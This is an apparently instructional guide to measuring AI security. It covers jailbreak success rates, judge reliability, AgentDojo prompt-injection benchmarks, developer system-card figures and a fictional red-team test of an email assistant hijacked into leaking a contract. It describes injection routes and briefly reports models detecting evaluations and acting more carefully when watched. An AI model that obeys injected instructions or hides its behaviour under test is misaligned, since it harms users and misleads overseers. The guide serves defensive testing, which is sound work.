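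The title refers to the finding that four judges did little better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. This makes the judges look worse than they are, because people had labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The result is still a good reason not to trust a single flagged response until a person has read it. Having several judges vote is not a reliable substitute, because they often agreed on the wrong answer.

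*The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) proposes counting a jailbreak as successful only if the judge rules the response harmful every time. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when the randomness was removed from the judge, so it came from the judge's inconsistency, not the attacks. The rule filters out lucky verdicts, but it can also discard real successes. If a judge recognises a real success 90% of the time, and each verdict is independent, it will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time.

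Testers of agents can often avoid a language model's misjudgements by checking mechanically whether the payment went out or the document arrived. Such a check can also be wrong, for instance if the test mailbox rejects large attachments, but testers can find and fix these errors much more easily than a language model's.

### Requests that broke no policy

A test whose goals aren't harmful is flawed even if its judge is perfect. The 160 requests in the resampling experiment came from Chu and colleagues, who wrote ten for each of 16 categories in AI companies' usage policies. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of the requests succeeded without any jailbreak, and in some categories the figure reached 80% to 94%.

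Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were innocent. Under "Adult Content", one asked for tips on using adult dating apps and another asked about the subscription model of adult websites. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten requests under "Political Activities", clearly not break it for two, and be borderline for seven. Several asked whether the model *could* produce campaign material, so a model could answer yes without producing any. Chu and colleagues had reported that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time in this category despite OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that this finding rests on invalid measurement.

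The objection also applies to the 83%, so that figure is not the share of dangerous requests that the model fulfilled. The objection affects the comparison with the 17 jailbreaks less, because those attacks used the same requests.

The equivalent mistake in a test of the email assistant would be to include documents that anyone may read. Suppose 40 of the 100 goals involve public newsletters and the other 60 involve confidential documents. If attackers obtain ten newsletters and two confidential documents, the reported rate is 12%, but the rate for confidential documents is 2/60, or about 3%.

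Unequal difficulty also distorts comparisons between kinds of harm. If the requests about hate speech are crude and those about fraud are subtle, a higher success rate in one category may reflect only how the testers wrote the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues consider such comparisons reasonable if both sets match what users of a deployed system ask. The result then describes typical use, though, and doesn't show that the system is inherently weaker in one area.

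### What to report beside the rate

A valid ASR still leaves out much of what an owner needs. Here are invented results for two versions of the email assistant.

| | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals achieved | 12 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| Worst loss | Meeting times | The contract |
| Median attempts to first success, where there was one | 60 | 3 |
| Successful attacks noticed in time to limit the harm | 9 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
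| Ordinary requests completed | 82% | 96% |

An ASR gives every success the same weight, regardless of severity. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) counts partly successful jailbreaks as successes, and labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* could mark malicious code as harmful even if it wouldn't run. Both choices make sense for studying whether a model complies, but the resulting rates don't measure how much damage an attacker could do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports severity separately, stating that testers had found no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak". Evaluators should define severity grades before the test, so that nobody can downgrade an embarrassing success afterwards.

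Testers can calculate the number of attempts to a first success from stored results. According to *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), if *k* of *M* stored attempts at a goal succeeded, the first success comes on average at attempt

(M + 1) / (k + 1)

when the attempts are put in random order. With four successes in 100 attempts, this is 101/5, or about 20. The attempts must really differ, because sending the same message 100 times to a system that always responds in the same way is one attempt. The paper takes the median only over goals with at least one success, so a report should also say how many goals were never achieved. A median of 20 is much less alarming if attackers achieved three goals than if they achieved 90. Multiplying by the price of a message gives only part of the cost, since testers may have spent weeks developing the attack before they sent the first one.

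Detection can limit how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the system notices each failed attempt with probability *d* and shuts the attacker out. The chance that the attacker succeeds before being shut out is

p / [p + (1 − p)d].

If *p* is 1% and *d* is 10%, this is about 9%. Without detection, an attacker who never gives up would eventually succeed. Detection loses most of its benefit if the attacker can return with a new account, so testers should check what happens after an alarm. They should also record whether the user noticed the hijacking, because a hidden one is a more serious failure than one the user can stop or report. Dziemian (2026) describes hidden hijacking as the aim of the Gray Swan contest.

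An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so testers also need to measure how well it does ordinary work with the same safeguards switched on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 acknowledges that the model's safeguards will continue to block some benign uses in exchange for a wider safety margin. When attacks are rare, even a filter with a small error rate can block far more genuine messages than attacks. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, and a filter catches 90% of attacks but also blocks 1% of genuine messages, it blocks about 111 genuine messages for every attack it catches, and users may turn it off.

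Reports should give absolute attack success rates, because a halved rate could mean a fall from 60% to 30% or from 2% to 1%. VentureBeat found that Google's documentation for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models without giving attack success rates for each part of the product.

### When one success settles the matter

Security specialists may object that a system that has failed once is insecure whatever its attack success rate, because an attacker needs to get in only once.

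One confirmed counterexample refutes an absolute claim, such as a developer's claim that the assistant can't forward a document without the user's approval. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that looks for such a counterexample from their argument, because it serves as an "existence proof" and doesn't measure anything.

One success can also be decisive if other people can reuse the attack. An attack found after 10,000 failures has a measured rate of 0.01%, but if the same message works on every mailbox, the rate for the next victim is close to 100%. Anthropic warns that a single malicious text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it. Testers who find a working attack should therefore repeat it on the same mailbox and on others, and report that success rate separately from the success rate of the search that found it.

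The objection is weaker when the owner has to choose between imperfect options. Contestants broke every model in the Gray Swan contest, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI has admitted prompt injection may never be fully solved. A rule that rejects any product after one successful attack would reject them all. It would not help the owner choose between two assistants or decide whether a new filter is worth adding, whereas success rates, numbers of attempts and severity do help with those decisions.

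How low an attack success rate must be to be acceptable depends on the number of attempts and the size of the loss. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate against Anthropic's browser agent as a meaningful risk. At 1% per independent attempt, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. An assistant's owner may accept that if each success reveals a meeting time. If one stolen contract could ruin the company, lowering the rate to 0.1% would still leave a 26% chance of at least one success over 300 attempts. The owner would do better to keep the contract out of any mailbox the assistant can read.

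## What benchmarks can and cannot contribute

A security benchmark is a published set of test cases with rules for scoring them, so that different people can run the same test on different systems. The developer of the email assistant could run one in an afternoon, because somebody else has already written the tasks, the attacks and the checks. But these were written for an imaginary system, so the developer still has to work out how much of the result applies to the real one.

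### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether text that an agent reads can hijack it. It simulates four workplaces: an office with email, a calendar and a cloud drive; a Slack messaging account; a travel agency; and a bank. Each workplace has a "state", which records every message, appointment and balance, and a set of tools that read or change it. When the agent sends an email, the tool updates the state without sending a real email.

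A user task is a legitimate request, such as counting the day's appointments. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as getting the agent to send the user's security code to an outside address. The testers insert the attacker's text into placeholders in the simulated data, such as the body of an email. Each user task comes with a list of the tool calls that solve it, so the testers can put the attack where the agent will read it.

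After each run, ordinary code checks the state to see whether the agent did what the user asked and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues decided against using a language model as the judge because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

The benchmark combines every user task with every attacker goal in the same workplace.

| Workplace | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
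| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Bank | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

It then produces three scores:

benign utility = user tasks solved without an attack / all user tasks

utility under attack = cases where the agent solves the user's task with no harmful side effects / all security cases

targeted attack success rate = cases where the attacker's goal is met / all security cases.

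Evaluators can use the two utility scores to identify an agent that resists attacks only by doing nothing. More capable models tended to be easier to hijack in the 2024 results, so some attacks probably failed because the agent couldn't complete the attacker's task, which *WASP* calls "security by incompetence". *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a useful control for this, in which AgentDojo gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request to see whether it can complete the task.

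The U.S. AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) describes its own version of the benchmark in *AgentDojo-Inspect*. The institute connected the benchmark to Inspect, a British government framework for running evaluations, fixed bugs, and removed some poor tasks. It also added attacker goals involving mass data theft to the office setting and built a fifth workplace with a command-line terminal, where the attacker tries to make the agent run hostile code.

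These changes made the benchmark larger. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a current edition, lists 14 attacker goals for the office instead of six, which brings the four original workplaces to

40 × 14 + 20 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 944 cases,

or 1,014 with the terminal. The extra cases also change what the overall percentage means, because the office now supplies 59% of the four workplaces' cases, up from 38%. If attackers hijack a model in 10% of office cases and 50% of the others, its overall rate is 35% on the original set and 26% on the larger one, although the model is the same.

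This may partly explain a large discrepancy in the published scores. The same attack succeeds against GPT-4o 47.7% of the time on AgentDojo's own leaderboard and 31.4% of the time in Inspect Evals, which also uses different software to run the agent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two figures are 7.3% and 8.5%. An AgentDojo score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which benchmark version and agent software produced it.

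### The attacker behind each kind of benchmark

In a jailbreak set, the attacker is the user. HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, are well-known public examples. Developers also keep private sets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed collection of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, written by attacker models that OpenAI had told to jailbreak its earlier models. A second test lets the attacker adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. These tests suit a public chatbot that might produce forbidden content, but they provide very little evidence about whether a stranger's message can make an agent send a contract.

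AgentDojo and other benchmarks with simulated tools model an attacker who writes content the agent reads. InjecAgent, also from 2024, is simpler: it gives the model one poisoned tool result, so it doesn't test agents that must choose their own tools over many steps. Researchers still use AgentDojo to compare current models. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers through all four of its simulated workplaces to see whether such comparisons hold when the attack takes a different route.

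Benchmarks for web and computer use, such as WASP, have the same attacker, but the agent reads pages or a screen and clicks. This difference in interface can greatly change how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%. A developer who relied on the coding test for a product that clicks through web pages would have underestimated the risk.

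Tests inside real products include more of the defences. Anthropic tested Claude for Chrome with the model alone, with the original safeguards and with improved ones, against an attacker that combined many techniques known to work. It has also run a live bug bounty across several kinds of agent. Willison describes a public challenge to steal a secret from a working email agent, in which all 6,000 attempts failed. That agent also ran on Opus 4.6, and its prompt had written rules against acting on instructions in emails. The rules, the task or the contestants' skill could explain why it did so much better than the agent with the graphical interface. Willison still advises against using such agents where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

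### What developers reported in 2026

System cards now contain many figures for prompt injection, but they measure different things.

OpenAI produces most of its figures with GPT-Red, a model that sends an attack, observes the response and revises the attack. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) update on 7 October, when those models became standard in ChatGPT. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on the update, puts Sol's resistance at 99.99% when a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions and 97.13% when the attack is hidden in outside content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) supports the equivalent figures for the previous generation.

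| System | Attacks | Counting rule | Attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect | Average per query | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Luna | GPT-Red, indirect | Average per query | 4.20% |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect | Average per query | 2.87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect | Average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 selected from Gray Swan's contests | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
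| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | The same 1,810 | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 attempts | 2.0% |

Astra's two figures, 0.21% and 8.5%, differ by a factor of 40. Repeated attempts explain some of the gap, since 15 independent attempts at 0.21% would succeed at least once about 3% of the time. The choice of attacker probably explains much of the rest. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the attack success rate fell about 18-fold for GPT-Red but only about threefold for Gray Swan's attacks, or about 3.5-fold per attempt if attempts are independent.

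OpenAI uses GPT-Red to train its models as well as to test them, so a model may improve more against GPT-Red than against other attacks. Gray Swan's attacks came from outside the company, so the threefold improvement against them is the better guide to how Astra would fare against unfamiliar attackers.

The Claude figures in the table come from The Decoder, which also gives 5.5% for the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic had described the result for Mythos 5, the model it assessed together with Fable 5, as the best yet on this benchmark. Anthropic and Astra's developer may not have used the same selection of attacks or the same safeguards, so the table doesn't establish that Opus 5 is four times as resistant as Astra. The Fable 5 figure applies only to that model, and a company that now uses Fable 5.2 needs a new result.

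OpenAI's tests of "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, are much closer to the email assistant's situation. In each of 100 runs, an agent received 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks written by GPT-Red, which had information about the agent's tools and its rules for asking the user's permission. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In a second test, GPT-Red revised a single email in response to the agent's behaviour, and all 2,638 attempts failed.

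This is impressive, although the attacks within a run share an attacker and an inbox. If each run counts as one trial, 100 clean runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 3% per inbox. Human testers also found weaknesses in how dots disclosed sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules and found that this solved the problem in the scenarios it retested. It acknowledges that some vulnerabilities remain, which typically take a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques. A buyer who saw only the automated result would not know about any of these weaknesses.

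### How a good score can mislead

Fixed attacks become less useful as tests over time. Debenedetti and colleagues note that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence that stops any particular attack, so they designed AgentDojo to accept new ones. But Inspect Evals comes with only one attack, a message that claims priority over the user's request. CAISI and AISI developed much stronger attacks but have not published them. Developers have had more than two years to prepare for the standard message, so a low success rate for that attack is now weak evidence of security.

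Testing with old attacks can also exaggerate progress. Suppose two models are equally robust, and each complies with a separate random 10% of 1,000 harmful prompts. If testers keep only the 100 prompts that worked on the older model, it will refuse none of them, while the newer one will refuse about 90. OpenAI acknowledges a milder version of this problem in its fixed jailbreak set, on which it expects older models to do badly because the attackers targeted them.

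Developers eventually retire tests that recent models pass almost every time. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests from the Astra card for this reason, one covering connected apps and the other covering search and function calling, where a model requests actions from software. According to NeuralTrust, an AI-security vendor, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 on the first test in June but only 0.910 on the second. The previous generation still failed the second test some of the time, so dropping that test makes the improvement since then harder to track.

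Public test cases can enter a model's training data, and the model may then do well because it has seen the answers. OpenAI suspects this happened with ExploitBench, which tests how well models can attack software using known vulnerabilities. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7% on it, but at most 5.5% on an internal version with vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026. The recent vulnerabilities may be harder, so contamination may not explain the whole gap. Scores on an injection benchmark such as AgentDojo could be inflated in the same way if a model learned to recognise the benchmark's companies or its standard attack.

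A model may also recognise that it is being tested. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this in 8.83% of cases, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic, which came from several models. If a model behaves more carefully when it suspects a test, its score will overstate how carefully it behaves in deployment.

Simulated permissions rarely match real ones. One defence in the AgentDojo paper makes the agent choose its tools before it reads any untrusted content. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only require reading, while the attacker needs to send or change something. But in 17% of cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. That share could be far higher for the email assistant, since users regularly ask it to read a message and reply.

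Real agent software can also contain flaws that a simulation lacks. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes two flaws that Microsoft disclosed in May. They were in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's software for connecting models to tools. An injected instruction could cause unauthorised code to run because of how the software handled the model's output. An agent that scores well with AgentDojo's harmless tools could still have this problem.

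Finally, like any attack success rate, the overall score does not account for severity. One of AgentDojo's attackers wants the agent to praise a hotel, and another wants as much of the user's money as possible. The average also obscures differences in success between goals. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of Slack cases but never achieved one travel goal, which required both booking an expensive hotel and emailing out the user's personal information. They often achieved one of the two, which the benchmark counted as a failure. An owner worried about personal information should look at the results for each goal and at what happened in the attacks counted as failures.

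### The case for running them anyway

A bad score is much easier to interpret than a good one, because most of these problems concern what a good score proves. If a public attack from 2024 still gets the email assistant to send out a security code, almost anyone could exploit that weakness, whatever the benchmark leaves out.

Benchmarks are also the cheapest way to do regression testing, a standard practice in software development that checks whether a change has made things worse. Suppose the developer replaces the assistant's model every month. A team of skilled attackers could test each new version, but they would try different attacks each time, and a rise from three successes to six might only mean that the team had improved. If a benchmark is run with the same cases, software and settings, a rise in the attack success rate from 2% to 6% probably comes from the new model, and the developer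 can examine the cases that changed.

Benchmarks also make it easier to compare defences. Debenedetti and colleagues ran several defences on the same cases and found that a filter for detecting injections raised so many false alarms that it seriously reduced the agent's usefulness. If different teams had run their own tests on different products, it would have been hard to separate the filter's effect from everything else.

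Developers can keep these advantages without relying on stale cases. They can freeze one set of cases to measure change over time, report results on new attacks separately to give a better idea of current security, and keep some cases private.

### A review of 100 agents

Some product comparisons don't involve attacks. In June 2026, *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (AIRQ; Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) rated 100 commercial and public agents in ten classes, from browser agents to business software. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) presented the ratings as a test that nearly nine in ten agents had failed.

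AIRQ's reviewers used public evidence to rate each agent on ten attack surfaces, six factors that affect how much damage a hijacked agent could do, and five kinds of defence, then adjusted the scores for published vulnerabilities. The method they describe does not include attacking the agents, so AIRQ is closer to a documentation audit than to a security evaluation.

The 11% is the share of agents with both a large attack surface and strong defences, not a pass rate. Another 33% had strong defences and a smaller attack surface, which Neelou and colleagues call the lowest-risk profile. By their scoring, 44% of the agents were well defended.

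Even the defence scores are uncertain, because the reviewers found public evidence for only 17% of the defence credits they awarded. An agent may rank highly because its vendor describes safeguards that nobody outside has checked. Neelou and colleagues also state that sandboxing, which limits what an agent's tools can reach, cuts remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6. They ran no attacks, so this figure reflects how they scored the agents, not a measured fall in break-ins.

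Adversa AI announced *AIRQ* (2026) as the first independent rating of its kind, but the company also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells security testing and protection for agents, and customers are more likely to buy if most agents look unsafe. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but a buyer should check the rankings before relying on them. The review is still a good source of questions for a vendor, such as whether the agent runs tools in a sandbox, and its advice to score an agent both as shipped and as configured is sound.

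### Choosing a benchmark

Evaluators should start from the threat model and look for a benchmark whose attacker enters by the same route, uses similar tools and has a similar goal. They should then list every part of the threat model the benchmark leaves out and test those parts by hand.

| Threat | Benchmark that covers part of it | Left to test by hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger emails the assistant to get the contract | AgentDojo's office cases | The phishing and outgoing filters, the permission check, the user's confirmation, attacks practised on another account |
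| A customer talks the shop's chatbot into a refund | A jailbreak set, for forbidden content only | The refund tool and its limits, repeated attempts from new accounts |
| A web page hijacks a browser agent | WASP or Gray Swan's computer-use cases | The sites where the user is logged in, the browser's own safeguards |
| A card thief probes the bank's fraud detector | None of those above | Everything, including how many payments the thief can try |

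A well-known benchmark that assumes the wrong attacker is worse than no benchmark if it leads the owner to believe that someone has tested the main threat. The bank, for example, would learn nothing about its fraud detector from a jailbreak score.

If a suitable benchmark exists, it makes sense to run it first. An assistant that fails cases published in 2024 needs fixing before its owner pays skilled people to attack it. Those people can then spend their time on the items in the right-hand column.

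## A complete evaluation of a live system

In this fictional example, fifty pilot users have been trying the email assistant, and its developer must now decide whether to offer it to all 400 employees of a large customer. The attacker is the fraudster, an outsider who wants confidential information and can do nothing to the user except send them an email. Anyone can buy the assistant, so the fraudster can also practise on an account of their own.

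### The plan

The developer and two testers agree on a plan before the first attack.

| Item | What the plan states |
| --- | --- |
| Target | Version 4.2 of the assistant, with the same language model, standing instructions, filters, permissions and confirmation step that the pilot users have |
| Assets | Ten items in the mailbox, graded from minor (meeting times) to severe (the contract) |
| Hijacking | The assistant's log shows that the model requested an email carrying an item to the attacker |
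| Leak | An item reaches an outside address or server |
| Effort | 160 hours of preparation, then 1,000 runs |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 1,000 runs whatever the results, or at once if a real person's data leaves the test accounts |
| Decision | Release if fewer than 1% of runs leak anything and no run leaks a severe item |

The testers put a unique made-up phrase in each of the ten items, so that a simple search of the logs will find any leak. They search both outgoing mail and web requests, because EchoLeak sent its data out in a web request. OWASP, a software security non-profit, recommends this kind of check. Its *AI security testing* states that looking for the harmful effect itself usually works better than scanning what the model writes.

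The stopping rule prevents the testers from ending the test because the results look good, or continuing it until the results look bad. The decision rule has two parts because one very damaging leak may not show up in an average.

A stranger can't know what the user will ask the assistant to do, so the testers prepare one message for each of the ten items and use it whatever the user asks for. They write about 300 drafts based on 14 ideas, try them on a practice account, and keep the draft that works best for each item. The user tasks on the practice account differ from those in the real test, so the testers can't pick messages that happen to suit the test. All ten chosen messages get past the phishing filter.

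The test itself uses 20 ordinary user tasks, such as summarising the morning's mail or replying to a supplier:

20 user tasks × 10 attacker goals = 200 pairs

200 pairs × 5 tries = 1,000 runs.

The testers try each pair five times because the model's responses vary. For the same reason, OWASP wants testers to report how often an attack works instead of a single pass or fail.

They also check that the assistant works normally. It sends the contract when its own user asks, and it completes 93 of 100 runs of the ordinary tasks when there is no attack. Whenever the assistant asks for confirmation, one of ten pilot users decides. The users know they are in a study of the assistant's mistakes, but not which messages the testers caused.

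### What the 1,000 runs show

| Attacker's goal | Runs | Model hijacked | Item leaked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meeting times | 100 | 18 | 5 |
| The contract | 100 | 3 | 1 |
| Eight other items | 800 | 9 | 0 |
| All goals | 1,000 | 30 (3%) | 6 (0.6%) |

The attacks hijack the model in 30 runs, or 3% of attempts. These runs come from 12 of the 200 pairs, so the rate per pair is 6%. The permission check and the outgoing filter let all 30 emails through. The users refuse 24 of them, and the other six reach the attacker.

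If every pair had been equally vulnerable, the 30 hijackings would have touched about 28 pairs instead of 12, so the weakness is concentrated. According to the logs, the user had asked the assistant to write to somebody in ten of the 12 pairs. To find out why the permission check stopped nothing, the testers follow another OWASP suggestion and send requests straight to the check, without the model. They find that it allows the assistant to write to any address.

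The assistant passes the first part of the decision rule, since 0.6% is below 1%. It fails the second because one run leaked the contract. That leak is 0.1% of all runs but 1% of the runs in which the attacker wanted the contract, and the 1% is the relevant figure for a fraudster who wants only the contract. With one success in 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. Even at 1%, a fraudster who sent the message to all 400 employees could expect about four thefts, if each employee had such a contract and used the assistant for similar tasks. OWASP warns testers not to dismiss a high-impact outcome just because they rarely observed it.

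All 1,000 runs used the same ten messages, so they provide little evidence about any other message. If the developer wants more confidence, spending another 160 hours on new ideas would help much more than another 1,000 runs.

### If users approve without reading

Pilot users caught 80% of the bad emails at the confirmation step, which cut the leak rate from 3% to 0.6%. The result therefore depends heavily on how carefully people read. The 80% comes from only 30 decisions, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%, which puts the leak rate between about 0.3% and 1.1%.

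People at work may also be less careful than people in a study. Let *h* be the hijacking rate, *b* the share of emails that users approve without reading, and *m* the share of bad emails that users miss even when they do read. Then

leak rate = h × [b + (1 − b) × m].

If the study's participants read everything, *h* is 3% and *m* is 20%.

| Emails approved without reading | Leak rate |
| --- | --- |
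| None | 0.6% |
| 25% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 1.8% |
| All | 3.0% |

The rate passes the developer's 1% limit once users approve one email in six without reading it. If they approve every email without reading it, the confirmation step has no effect, and the contract leaks in three of its 100 runs instead of one.

The developer can estimate *b* from the pilot logs. Suppose users approved 35% of emails within two seconds, too quickly to have read them. The leak rate in normal use would then be about 1.4%, and the assistant would fail both parts of the rule. This estimate may be a little high, since some of those emails were probably short replies that the user had dictated. Even so, the developer can no longer treat the result as acceptable apart from one leaked contract, because user approval, the only safeguard that stopped any of the hijacked emails, appears too weak.

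Attackers can also make users less careful. OWASP advises testers to attack human approval with urgent wording, confusing requests and "approval fatigue", in which people who see too many requests start to agree automatically. The ten messages in this test were not designed to do any of this, so even the 80% may overstate how well the confirmation step works.

The developer changes the permission check so that the assistant can't send anything confidential to an address the user has never written to. This is a better fix than asking users to read more carefully. The model will still follow the fraudster's instructions about as often as before, but a hijacking does no harm if the check blocks it. The check can also fail, for example if the software doesn't recognise a passage copied from the contract as confidential, so the testers have to attack it as well.

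### Production or a copy

The testers run the 1,000 attacks on a copy of the assistant, so a mistake can't send a real customer's mail to a stranger. They can also restore the mailbox after every run, so that nothing the assistant remembers from one attack affects the next, and switch off one defence at a time.

OWASP tells testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production, and to send attacks through the whole system instead of directly to the model, so that the test includes the filters. Some parts of a live system are hard to copy. For example, the live phishing filter learns from users' "not spam" marks, so a copy made last month differs slightly from the current filter.

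The testers therefore repeat the 12 successful pairs on the production system, using test accounts. They hijack the model in 26 of 60 runs, compared with 30 of 60 on the copy. A small drop is not surprising, because the testers chose pairs that had already worked on the copy. If they had hijacked the model in only two or three runs, they would have needed to find out how the two systems differed before trusting any of the other results.

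Test accounts need realistic contents. An assistant will almost certainly read the attacker's message in a mailbox of five messages, but may never find it in a normal mailbox. For assistants that search a collection of documents, OWASP similarly advises testers to put the attack in a document and let the system find it in the usual way. It also advises trying documents only loosely related to the user's question, as well as those certain to rank first. The accounts should contain only invented people and documents, since a successful test would otherwise leak real information.

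### Who tests, and with how much access

The developer's own staff know the system and can start quickly, but they share its designers' assumptions and may not want to embarrass colleagues just before a release. Outsiders are more likely to try something unexpected, and customers have more reason to believe them, although the developer pays them and may hope for a favorable report. In this example, one tester works for the developer and the other for a security firm. Together they need to understand machine learning and conventional hacking, both of which OWASP considers necessary for testing agents.

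Even the largest companies' choice of outside evaluators is controversial. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that critics say Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small non-profits and private research organisations, and ask why the companies don't use established security firms. The criticism has some force for testing networks and permissions, but less for judging how a model behaves, because many established firms have little experience of it.

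Testers work faster with the design documents, source code and logs. This needn't make the simulated attacker unrealistically strong, provided the testers take only actions that a real attacker could take. They can read the phishing filter's code to save a week of guessing, but they still have to send the attack as an email from an outside address. If an attack depends on this inside knowledge, the testers have to say so in the report, because a fraudster might never obtain it.

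OWASP gives an example of how to set these limits. A company has a private model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. The tester skips attacks that need the model's parameters, since an outsider is very unlikely to steal them. The tester then sends images to the model and adjusts them according to its answers, but finds no attack that is both feasible and harmful. The plan describes the attacker as an experienced specialist with several days to spare, and a collection of horse photographs labelled with ages is available. The tester therefore trains a substitute model on those photographs and finds images that fool it. Some also fool the real model, and one would cause unacceptable harm, so the system fails. The system would have passed if the plan had allowed the attacker only an afternoon.

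### When to test again

OWASP recommends running the test regularly and at least before each deployment. Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, an article from the security company SecureLayer7, suggests retesting whenever the model or its instructions change, and perhaps every three months even if nothing has. The company sells such tests, but the advice is reasonable because attackers' methods improve even when the product hasn't changed.

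The developer doesn't have to repeat everything each time.

| Change | What to repeat |
| --- | --- |
| New or retrained language model | All 1,000 runs, and a search for new attacks |
| New standing instructions | All 1,000 runs |
| New tool, or wider permissions | The threat model first, then attacks that could use the tool |
| New version of a filter | Attacks meant to get past that filter, and the ordinary tasks |
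| A fix for a known flaw | The original attack, variations on it, and attempts to get round the fix |
| No change for three months | A few days' search for new attacks |

A new model disrupts the existing tests more than any other change. The ten messages were the best of 300 drafts against the old model, so they may fail against the new one simply because it is a different model. A new tool can matter more to the system's security than a new model. For example, if the assistant can now open web pages, the author of any page it visits becomes a possible attacker.

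A small difference between two tests may be due to chance. If attackers hijack the new model in 20 runs instead of 30, the gap of ten is weak evidence of improvement, because chance alone typically produces a difference of about √(20 + 30) ≈ 7 between two such counts. The evidence is even weaker here because all the runs draw on the same ten messages.

### Permission to attack

Breaking into a computer system without the owner's consent is a crime in most countries, even if the intruder means well. The testers' contract therefore lists the accounts and machines they may attack, the dates, the methods they may not use, what they must do with any data they obtain, and whom to call if something goes wrong. It should also specify who may publish the results, since developers sometimes suppress unwelcome reports when they can.

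The developer can give permission only for what it controls. In this example, it rents the language model from one company and its mail servers from another. Both may have terms that forbid attacks, and the model's supplier might close the developer's account after seeing hundreds of suspicious prompts. The testers need written agreement from each company, or they have to leave its part out of the test and record the omission.

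A bug bounty gives anyone who follows its rules permission to test the system. It can be a good source of attacks nobody on the team thought of, but its rules affect which attacks people look for. A programme that pays for stolen passwords and excludes prompt injection won't attract anyone to work on the fraudster's problem. The rules should also allow for the randomness of models, because a company that rejects any attack it can't reproduce on the first try would usually miss one that works 3% of the time.

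Independent researchers, who have neither a contract nor a bounty programme, take the largest legal risk. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for security research done in good faith. The policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account, and it has no effect abroad. Some companies promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules, but a promise from the assistant's developer doesn't bind the model's supplier. The safest course is for researchers to attack only their own accounts, stop once they have shown that the flaw exists, and ask before any test that could involve another person's data.

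### What governments ask for

Neither the US nor the EU requires exactly the test described here. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, companies that train and deploy the most advanced models should have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The controls cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from getting into other systems in unintended ways.

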